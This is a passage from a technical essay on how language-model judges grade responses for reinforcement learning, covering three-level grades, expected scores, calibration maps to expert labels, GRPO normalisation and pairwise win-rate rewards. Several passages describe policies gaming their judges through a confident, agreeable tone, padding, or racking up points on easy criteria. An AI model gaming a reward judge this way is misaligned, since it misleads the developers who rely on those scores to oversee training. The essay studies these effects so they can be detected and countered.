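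The zeros follow from the algebra, so they are a check on the calculation, not a finding about judges. The experiment adds an estimate of how visible a stretch becomes on scales fitted to a real judge's marks. It doesn't show that training causes stretches, since Cole constructed all 14. No human validated the judge's grades, so even a clear change in them is only indirect evidence about the quality of the responses.

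To distinguish ordinary improvement from other changes, Cole assumes that ordinary improvement comes from a single underlying ability that affects every criterion, some more strongly than others. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption predicted how grades changed during training better than assuming no change, although its errors were well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, it predicted the share of responses in each grade less accurately than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 against 0.106. Cole suggests that different clinical tasks may improve different criteria.

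The stretch theorem doesn't depend on that assumption, so the failure does not refute it. But the stretches all come from mathematics and science, where an answer key can often replace the judge, and none come from open-ended health advice, where a judge is needed more.

### Changes that three grades still miss

The theorem also requires the judge's cut-offs to stay fixed. In the Gaussian example, a judge that raised its lower cut-off from 0.35 to 0.47 would give no credit to 43% of the unstretched responses. The grades would look the same as after the 1.5-fold stretch. Cole found such drift during training. The largest shift left after allowing for ordinary improvement was about eight times the typical sampling noise on MATH and more than five times on SciBench. Because the judge model never changed, the shift must come from the policy's new responses or from a poor fit of the statistical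 model.

A rise in scores across all the criteria is even harder to detect. Suppose the policy adopts a confident, agreeable tone that raises the judge's score on every criterion, especially those that depend most on overall ability. The latent scores would have the same distribution as after a real improvement, so reporting them to many decimal places would not distinguish the two. Cole constructed two policies with identical probabilities for all 2,187 possible patterns of grades on the seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy on MATH differed by 18 percentage points. Only evidence from outside the judge's scores, such as an answer key or expert marks, could distinguish them.

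Ordinary training may rarely reduce accuracy while producing grades that exactly match those from ordinary improvement. Cole searched four pools of responses for naturally occurring cases and found none. In ten other runs, Cole deliberately rewarded presentation and penalised sound reasoning. All ten produced patterns of grades that ordinary improvement didn't explain, though pass/fail verdicts might have revealed the problem too.

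### Splitting and grading as separate choices

The debate over yes/no criteria often combines two decisions that developers make: whether to judge the response as a whole or one criterion at a time, and how many grades each judgement can have.

| | Two grades | More than two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | correct or incorrect | a holistic score from 1 to 10 |
| Each criterion | met or not met | 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion |

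Splitting a judgement into yes/no criteria already provides some partial credit. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports that a single 0-or-1 reward for the outcome gave every response in many groups a zero, while summing yes/no criteria gave more varied rewards. By Bhattarai and colleagues' formula, three criteria with different weights allow up to 8 distinct totals if each is yes/no and up to 27 if each has three grades.

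A sum of yes/no marks gives a response partial credit for meeting some of the criteria, but nothing for criteria it nearly meets. Graded marks on each criterion also credit these near misses, provided that the judge can recognise partial success.

### Checklist items scored from 0 to 100

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025), the judge scores each response from 0 to 100 on a checklist of yes/no questions, rather than answering yes or no. A language model turns each user instruction into questions such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" and gives each one a weight. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produces 25 scores per question, and the researchers average them. If a short program can check the requirement exactly, its result of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's score.

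The prompt describes five points on the scale: 100 for an optimal response, 75 for one with room for minor improvement, 50 for one that is acceptable despite notable flaws, 25 for one that shows awareness of the requirement but handles it badly, and 0 for one with a critical error. In the prompt's example, the user wants a factually detailed and funny sentence about a vegan meat substitute. An answer with one interesting fact gets 75 for factual detail because it could include more.

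Factual detail comes in degrees, but some checklist items are either met or not. When the request was to write a sentence with the word "dense", the judge scored two correct sentences 97.3 and 96.6. Both contain the word, so the extra precision is spurious for that item.

The training method removes many of these near-ties. Viswanathan and colleagues generate two responses to each instruction, keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and train the policy to prefer the response with the higher weighted average. The method uses the graded scores to select pairs and rank the two responses in each, but it does not use their exact values as rewards.

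The study also shows how splitting the judgement affects results when the scale stays the same. For comparison, the same judge scored each response as a whole 25 times from 0 to 100, using a nearly identical prompt without a checklist. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the original model met all the constraints 71.4% of the time. Training on these whole-response scores lowered this to 70.3%, and training with the checklist raised it to 75.3%, or 73.8% if the checklist method didn't use programs. These results support judging items separately, but they don't show whether a score from 0 to 100 works better than a yes or no on each item. Testing that would require training on both with the same checklist.

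Averaging repeated yes/no verdicts can also produce intermediate values, but only if the judge's verdict varies. The judge that Yazdani and colleagues used almost never changed its verdict, so nearly every average would have been 0 or 1. Even when verdicts vary, the average measures how often the verdict is yes, which may not match how fully the response meets the criterion.

### What half credit rewards

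A judge can detect a change in the policy without rewarding quality faithfully. Cole's theorem holds wherever the second cut-off lies, as long as it stays fixed. A judge that gave half credit to answers experts consider worthless could therefore still reveal a stretch, but training on its scores would teach the policy to write such answers.

The value assigned to the middle grade can also change which response ranks higher. Suppose one response fully meets one of two equally weighted criteria and misses the other, while a second response partly meets both. They tie if partial success is worth 0.5, but the first wins if it is worth 0.3 and the second wins if it is worth 0.7. Cole recommends marks of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the theorem concerns only the boundaries between grades and doesn't justify making the middle one worth exactly half.

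*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 to train a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points. These gains show that training with half credit can work, but they don't isolate its contribution, because the method also wrote new criteria throughout training. It kept the new criteria whose marks had the highest standard deviation across responses, which favours criteria that split responses between full credit and none. If half the responses get 1 and the rest get 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if the rest get 0.5, it is 0.25.

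Half credit can also make it easier to collect points without doing the most important thing well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy trained on a weighted sum of criterion scores can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, limit this problem when training a model to answer questions about images. Programs check the criteria that have exact answers, and a judge marks the rest as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward becomes zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them, so a response can earn partial credit on at most one essential criterion.

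The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes another system for writing research reports, whose developers tried half credit and abandoned it. Strong judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" than on the other verdicts. The developers then counted partial success on a requirement as failure and penalised a partial fault as a full one. Some extra disagreement is expected for a middle grade, because it has a boundary on each side and the others have only one. A similar explanation applies to ResearchRubrics, where agreement was higher with two levels than with three. But disagreement about the middle grade still adds noise to a reward, whatever its cause.

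Cole's argument about hidden changes requires developers only to record the middle grade, not to reward it. Step-DeepResearch's judge chooses among three verdicts, which the team then converts to two, so the team could monitor the policy with the original verdicts and still train it on the stricter marks. The policy would earn nothing for a near miss, but the team could see changes in the share of near misses.

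## The case for correcting graded scores

The Step-DeepResearch developers dropped half credit because their judges disagreed about it. Developers can instead keep graded scores and correct them. A judge that outputs a 4 also computes a probability for every other level, and those probabilities may separate responses that all received a 4. If a judge's errors are consistent, as they were when most judges marked the ELLIPSE essays too low, developers can measure them against a sample of expert scores and correct for them.

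### Reading the score distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. When a judge is about to print a score, these include the probabilities of the levels on the scale. Developers usually take the most likely level. They can instead compute the expected score,

$$E=\frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$. Dividing by the sum removes any probability on tokens that aren't levels. The table shows two invented responses.

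| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.60 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

Both responses would receive a printed 4, but the judge's probabilities favour response B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether such differences are meaningful. Four judges picked the preferred response in pairs from the RewardBench and MT-Bench benchmarks, with ties earning half a point. The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

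Nearly all of that gain comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the right response had the higher expected score in 72% of those. Because a tie counts as half a point, breaking these ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 of 7.1 points. Where the most likely scores already differed, using the expected score made little net difference.

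Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring removes much of this extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The model writes out one line of argument, and its score then follows from that argument. When researchers took the expected score for each response, accuracy was higher without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Written reasoning usually helped in a separate test, where judges named the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on this task fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning. All four judges date from 2024, so these results may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length before answering.

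Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found similar benefits when they combined the scores of six small judges. They trained a program on human scores to weight the judges differently for each response. The combined scores' rank correlation with human scores averaged 0.26 when the program used only the printed scores, 0.31 when it used only the expected scores, and 0.38 when it also used summaries of the probabilities.

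These methods require access to the judge's probabilities, which not every provider offers. Developers without access can approximate the expected score by averaging many ratings from the judge, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with 25 ratings per checklist item.

### Ties and unstable ratings

A single printed rating doesn't show how much a judge's scores vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time.

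Ties were also common. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied on 42.5% and got 7.4% wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%, while correct orderings rose to 61.2% and wrong ones to 11.7%. The increase in correct orderings was about 72% of the net drop in ties, close to the accuracy with which GPT-4o's expected scores broke its ties. The preferences in this test came from GPT-4, not from people.

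Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways to recover finer scores from a judge. They computed the expected score, measured the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was good, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the judge's internal activations. The first two methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points compared with using printed scores from 1 to 10 and breaking ties at random. The probe helped with judges whose probabilities were poorly calibrated, but it requires training data and access to the judge's internals.

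The benefit was smaller when the task was to predict a response's rating rather than choose between two responses. Expected scores and printed scores from 1 to 10 had similar correlations with human and GPT-4 ratings, close to 0.6 for the strongest judges. The probability of "yes" did worse because most of its values were close to 0 or 1.

Breaking ties can also make a judge more consistent with itself. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measured how often a judge's separate scores for two responses conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. Its method asks the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and converts the expected score back to the original scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. But equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so a method that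 produces fewer ties has an advantage on this measure.

*TrustJudge* also proves that two distributions can have the same printed score but different expected scores, as responses A and B do. An expected score still discards information. A response certain to get a 4 and one equally likely to get a 3 or a 5 both have an expected score of 4.

None of this corrects a judge whose whole distribution is too high or too low. If nearly all the probability for an essay is on levels 1 and 2, the expected score can't reach the 4 that experts gave it. Liu and colleagues show that the expected score minimises mean squared error if the judge's distribution is calibrated to human scores. The star-rating predictions in *CORDIAL* do not meet that condition because they were overconfident and biased in one direction.

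### Choosing the scale

Changing the scale is easy, but studies have reached different conclusions about which scale is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six model judges to score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could give fractional scores on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in precision. The researchers compared the students' average scores with the models' using an intraclass correlation, which, like Lin's coefficient, falls when the two sets of scores have different means or spreads. The correlation was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

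The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, and it reverses on some benchmarks. For sentence similarity (STS-B), 0–100 gave the highest agreement, 0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5. For chatbot answers (MT-Bench), 0–10 did best, at 0.570 against 0.517. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The pooled figures also overstate how well the judges grade answers. On three of the six benchmarks, agreement was below 0.6 on every scale, and pooling raises it because average scores differ so much between tasks.

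Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that models rated slightly more accurately on finer scales. Ten models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each on two coarser scales (1 to 7 and −3 to 3) and two finer ones (0 to 1 and 0 to 100), using three lengths of prompt. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the mean absolute error was 0.44 for the finer scales and 0.55 for the coarser ones.

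Part of this difference is due to rounding. The human scores were averages of 10 or 15 ratings, so most were not whole numbers. A judge that can give only whole numbers from 1 to 7 would miss such an average by about 0.25 even if it rounded perfectly. Another cause is the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as "neutral", although a harmless sentence belonged at −3. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, but with the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the toxicity judges' averages differed by only 0.07 points between scales.

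Liu and colleagues conclude that the best scoring range depends on the task and the judge. They tried ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on 30 combinations of dataset and model, and each range had the highest rank correlation with human scores in at least one combination. In a separate test on 24 combinations, they used labelled validation data to choose the range and the method of extracting the score. The average rank correlation on new data was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for always using expected scores on 1–5 and 0.181 on 1–10. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257, so choosing with labelled data achieved little of the possible improvement over a fixed 1–10 scale.

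### Clarifying the rubric

If judges and experts interpret a rubric differently, clearer wording might bring their scores closer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a method that rewrites the rubric without using any human scores. Five judges applied each part of a rubric to a sample of responses. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most and, as a control, the same number of other parts. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance but recorded the plan in their own files, not in an outside registry.

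On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, the rewritten rubric raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the other parts had little effect. Although the judges applied the rubric more uniformly, their rank correlation with the experts barely changed (by −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

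A rank correlation doesn't show whether the judges became more or less strict, so the new wording could still have reduced an offset on SummEval. On HealthBench, where the judges and physicians marked each criterion as met or not met, macro F1 fell by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement among the judges did not meet the study's threshold for an effect on HealthBench or USR.

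Prompt wording can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges whether answers to difficult questions matched a reference answer, the share of errors that were wrong acceptances fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, but accuracy hardly changed. Developers can shift a judge's scores by editing the prompt, but they need expert labels to know how far to shift them.

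### Fitting a map from judge scores to expert scores

With those labels, developers can convert the judge's scores afterwards without changing the judge. Suppose experts score 100 responses that the judge has already scored from 1 to 5. The judge gives no 5s. The experts give 5 responses a 1, 10 a 2, 35 a 3, 35 a 4 and 15 a 5, for an average of 3.45. The table shows what three kinds of map would do with these invented scores.

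| Judge's score | Responses | Experts' average | Linear map | Monotone map | Quantile map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.40 | 3.14 | 3.37 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.37 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.20 | 4.02 | 4.20 | 5 |

The linear map is the straight line that minimises the squared distance to the experts' scores, here 2.27 + 0.44 times the judge's score. The monotone map comes from isotonic regression, which also produced the corrected hospital diagnosis scores. It replaces each judge score with the experts' average for those responses, then merges neighbouring levels whose averages are in the wrong order. On average, the experts gave slightly higher scores to responses the judge scored 2 than to those it scored 3, so both levels become 3.37.

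Quantile matching ignores which response received which score and lines up the two distributions:

$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of judge scores at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ maps that share to the lowest level at which the experts' cumulative share is at least as large. The judge gave a 1 to 10% of the responses. Of the experts' scores, 5% are 1 and 15% are 2 or lower, so a 1 from the judge becomes a 2. Similarly, 40% of the judge's scores are 2 or lower, and the experts' cumulative share reaches that level at a score of 3, so a 2 becomes a 3.

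The next table compares the corrected scores with the experts' scores for the same 100 responses. The last row shows the result of giving every response the experts' average score.

| | Average | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.45 | 1.05 | – |
| Judge, uncorrected | 2.70 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| Linear map | 3.45 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Monotone map | 3.45 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Quantile map | 3.70 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
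| 3.45 for every response | 3.45 | 0 | 1.05 |

All three maps greatly reduce the offset. The quantile map also keeps the spread of scores close to the experts', but it has a higher squared error than a constant score. The linear and monotone maps have lower errors but compress the scores even more than the judge did, for the same reason that a judge with noisy impressions should report cautious scores.

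This conflict between spread and accuracy depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. If a map gives the judge's scores the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$ as the experts' scores, and the two correlate at $\rho$, the mean squared error is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The best linear map has an error of $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, and always predicting the experts' mean has an error of $\sigma^2$. Matching the spread therefore beats predicting the mean only if the correlation is above 0.5, and in the example it is 0.39.

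### How many labels a map needs

Morandi compared a linear map with a much more flexible one. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) uses a simulated judge whose scores were 0.71 points too high on average and also followed an S-shaped distortion. The target scores came from GPT-4, which stood in for human raters. The linear map assumes

$$y\sim\mathcal{N}(\alpha+\beta j,\ \sigma^2)$$

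where $j$ is the judge's score and $y$ the target. The map is Bayesian, so it starts from the weak assumption that the judge needs no correction ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) and updates it with each label. In its hierarchical form, rubrics share information, which lets a new rubric with five labels borrow from the others. The flexible map uses a small neural network that moves each score in small steps to its corrected position, so it can learn a curve of almost any rising shape.

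With 100 labels, the linear and neural maps both brought the average score to within 0.08 points of the target. With 1,500 labels, they did about equally well on the average, but the neural map predicted individual scores better, with a mean absolute error of 0.320 against 0.359. The neural map also reproduced the distribution of scores better than the linear map with 1,500 labels, but worse with 100. The linear map gains little beyond 30 to 50 labels because it can only fit a straight line, however much data it has.

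The average is easy to restore because it requires estimating only one number, the average difference between judge and expert scores. If those differences have a standard deviation of one point, expert labels on 100 random responses give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1. The errors on individual responses remain, and no number of labels can remove the part that the judge's score doesn't predict. Morandi points out that a map giving every response the average score would restore the mean without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The simulated judge also made correction easier than usual, because its corrected scores correlated with the target at about 0.9, while real judges often correlate with human scores at around 0.5.

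Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 correction methods with real human ratings. They used five datasets with five-level scales and four judges, including GPT-5, and set aside 30% of the data for testing. Their version of quantile matching, which updates the two distributions after each new label, ranked first overall. Its median mean absolute error was 0.53, 31% lower than the uncorrected judges' error. The median share of exact matches rose by about the same proportion, to 55%.

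The method needed few labels. After 100 labels, a typical run's error was about 9% above the lowest it ever reached, and after 200 it was 5 to 6% above. Methods that fit all their data at once improved by only 4.3% with ten times as many labels. These figures are for a single judge and attribute, such as the coherence of summaries, and a map for another attribute needs its own labels.

The gains are measured against the uncorrected judge, which can be a low standard. On HelpSteer2, one of the five datasets, giving every reply the same score matches human ratings more often than the low-priced language models in the nine-panel study did. A correction that raises exact agreement on this dataset may have learned little more than which score is most common.

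None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric. The other datasets use the same criteria throughout, so one map can correct for how a judge misreads them. A 3 for one BiGGen prompt may need a different correction from a 3 for another, but the map corrects both by the same amount. This is a serious problem for training with rubrics written for a single question, such as the one a language model wrote for the bicarbonate question.

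Correction also made cheaper judges more competitive. Averaged over the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, and 70% of the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B. The smallest judges gained less. For one of them, Qwen3.5-2b, the gap widened, and the model also failed to return a usable score in up to 20% of cases.

### Wrong orders and ties

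The smaller judges became better at giving the right mark but not at ranking responses. Across the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested, the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. If a judge gives a padded answer a 4 and a better, shorter one a 3, a non-decreasing correction can't put the shorter answer first. Morandi's neural map has the same limit, because the paths along which it moves scores can't cross.

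Reversing the order of two answers requires information beyond their scores, such as their lengths. A correction that also uses length could learn that a judge overrates long answers, but it would need enough labels to separate padding from useful detail.

A map also can't separate responses with the same score, and it can create new ties. In the invented example, the monotone map gave the judge's 2s and 3s the same value. The quantile map turns a 4 into a 5, so if the judge later gave its first 5, that response would tie with the earlier 4s. Starting from expected scores avoids many ties, but it barely improved the match with human scores here. When Subasic and colleagues applied quantile matching to the judge's whole score distribution, the median error stayed at 0.53, although the distribution of corrected scores matched the human distribution slightly better.

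Correction improves the scores but leaves their order unchanged, and the order matters more for training. Group normalisation would cancel most linear corrections, and a nonlinear correction changes only the distances between rewards.

### When the policy changes

Morandi names two assumptions behind any such map. The labelled responses must come from the same source as the responses whose scores the map will correct, and neither the judge nor the human raters may change in the meantime. Training is meant to change the policy's responses, so it breaks the first assumption.

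Suppose a policy's responses have an average quality of 5 out of 10, and the judge's scores are right on average but noisy enough that the best linear map halves each score's distance from 5. If training then raises the average quality to 7, the judge's scores also average 7, but the old map gives an average of 6 and so shows only half the improvement. The map would also give 6 if quality were still 5 but a confident style had raised the judge's scores by two points.

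As with the agreeable tone in Cole's analysis, developers can't distinguish the two cases using only the judge's scores, so they need new expert labels. Subasic and colleagues and Morandi tested their maps on held-out responses from the same datasets, where this problem doesn't arise. To correct scores throughout training, developers would have to collect labels for the policy's latest responses and refit the map as the policy changes. A single refit takes 100 to 200 labels for each judge and criterion, which is affordable for a fixed rubric with a few criteria, but not for thousands of criteria that each apply to one prompt.

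## The case for using only the order of responses

A correction map needs new expert labels as the policy changes, and it mostly preserves the order of the responses. Supporters of order-only rewards therefore question whether developers need accurate scores. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same prompt, so a judge that scores responses a point too high, or uses only half the scale, could still train a policy well if it ranks those responses correctly.

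### What group normalisation cancels

Suppose a judge gives the responses to a prompt the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A second judge gives each response $a+br_i$ instead, where $b$ is positive. Its mean is $a+b\bar r$ and its standard deviation is $b\sigma_r$, so the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\frac{(a+br_i)-(a+b\bar r)}{b\,\sigma_r}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

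Both $a$ and $b$ have dropped out. An offset changes only $a$, and uniform compression changes $b$, so neither affects training. In the five-response example from the first section, the judge's score is always 3.5 plus half the experts' score. The table shows the advantages for that example and two variations.

| | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
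| Judge | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| Judge's scores, halved and rounded | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | −1.60, −0.27, −0.27, 1.07, 1.07 |
| A judge that compresses only the top of the scale | 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | −1.77, −0.35, 0.35, 0.71, 1.06 |

The policy would get the same update from this judge as from the experts. Halving the judge's scores wouldn't change the update if the halved scores were kept exact. On a scale of whole numbers, though, they have to be rounded, here upwards, so the best two responses tie and normalisation can't separate them. Expected scores can prevent some of these ties.

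The judge in the last row ranks the responses correctly but scores the good ones closer together. The best response leads the second-best by 0.35 instead of 0.71, and the middle response, which the experts rate as average, gets a positive advantage. Normalisation can't correct this because no single $a$ and $b$ turn one set of scores into the other. A reward that depends only on order would be the same for both sets.

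GRPO already uses only the order of responses when each prompt has just two, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains. The higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by one point or nine.

### Noise on a narrow scale

Uniform compression of scores is harmless only if it shrinks the judge's random errors along with the real differences between responses. A judge that moves its noisy impressions towards the average shrinks both, but a judge may instead shrink the real differences while making random errors as large as before.

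Suppose the quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Quality then accounts for 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in the scores. If the judge's scores reflect only half of each difference in quality but its errors stay the same size, that share falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Normalisation rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, but half of their variance is still noise.

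*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a scoring model gives nearly identical scores to all the images generated from a prompt. Normalisation then magnifies meaningless differences, and the image generator learns to exploit them. The paper calls this "illusory advantage" and replaces the scores with pairwise preferences.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how far the magnification can go when the reward is a fraction. The paper describes training language models to recommend items, where an item's reward can be the share of people who named it. If only one of eight lists contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one of the 40 people named the item or all of them did.

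Single yes/no rewards are safer because their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50 in a group of eight with at least one success and one failure. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. A weighted sum of many yes/no criteria can have a much smaller standard deviation, because responses may differ only on one minor criterion. In one run with fractional rewards, training became unstable after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the 40-fold magnification as a worst case.

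### Leaving out the standard deviation

A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

The paper objects to the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary, typically the very easy and very hard ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that a small denominator can make training unstable. In the experiments of *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), omitting the division made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, and made little difference when they were well spread. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The last two papers studied reasoning tasks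 with checkable answers, so they don't show how noise in a judge's scores behaves.

Omitting the division also brings back the effect of the judge's compression. In the five-response example, the experts' scores give advantages from −4 to 4, while the judge's give −2 to 2. If the judge compresses its scores equally on every prompt, a higher learning rate can make up for the smaller updates. But if it compresses scores on legal questions more than on medical ones, the policy learns less from the legal questions for no good reason. Developers who use scores must therefore either magnify the noise on some prompts or rely on the judge to use its scale consistently across prompts.

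### Training on win rates

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, avoid the judge's scale by rewarding each response for the comparisons it wins. The policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt. For one criterion at a time, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. The reward is the share of the other responses that a response beats:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{i\succ j}$$

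Here $y_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ and 0 otherwise. Five responses in a consistent order earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, regardless of the size of the differences between them. Any rescaling that keeps the order, including the uneven compression in the table above, leaves these rewards unchanged.

Motwani and colleagues combine win rates with Dr. GRPO, which limits the effect of random choices by the judge because it doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. If it can't tell them apart and picks at random, the standard deviation is typically about 0.19, so the advantages are little more than half as large. Dividing by the standard deviation would have made them equally large. Dr. GRPO doesn't protect against a judge that is consistent for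 a bad reason, such as always picking the longer response.

The judge must still be right more often than wrong. Motwani and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of training with small steps, the policy's quality rises in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the difference in quality between two of the policy's responses and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the average difference is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 75% of the time, the value is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It falls to zero when the responses are equally good or the judge is guessing, and it is negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse response.

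In their main experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Training began with one criterion, whether the story addressed its prompt, and added another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally. They also trained versions with absolute scores, and versions that used all the criteria from the start. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's on the FictionBench benchmark.

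| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Win rates | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Win rates beat absolute scores by 12 points when all the criteria were used from the start and by 18 when they were added gradually. Adding criteria gradually made much less difference. The change from 69.6% to 73.9% could be chance, because a FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories, and three runs with the criteria in random order scored from 73.9% to 81.0%.

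FictionBench also tests models with the same kind of comparison that the win-rate reward uses. Creative Writing Bench can test models either by comparing stories or by scoring them individually. With gradual criteria, the model trained on win rates beat the original in 69.3% of comparisons, and the one trained on absolute scores beat it in 61.4%. But when GPT-5.2 scored the stories individually against a rubric, the two models got 50.1 and 49.8 out of 100. Comparisons may detect improvements that rubric scores miss, or training on comparisons may teach a model to write stories that win comparisons.

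Three professional annotators preferred the win-rate model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which shows that the whole method improved the writing. They did not compare the win-rate model's stories with those of the model trained on absolute scores, so their judgements do not settle whether training on win rates works better than training on absolute scores.

The advantage of win rates nearly disappeared on health questions. With gradual criteria, absolute scores improved the model's HealthBench result by 13.4% and win rates by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify than criteria such as whether a story has a clear plot. Absolute scores may already be accurate on such health criteria, in which case comparing responses would add little. They infer this from the training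 results and do not compare the judge's scores with physicians' marks.

Pairwise comparison also requires more judgements than absolute scoring. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require at least 364 comparisons per prompt, while absolute scoring requires 104 judgements. With 16 responses, the figures are 1,560 and 208. Motwani and colleagues propose tournaments in which each response is compared with only some of the others, which would reduce the number of comparisons but make the win rates less precise.

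### Lawyers' scores and comparisons

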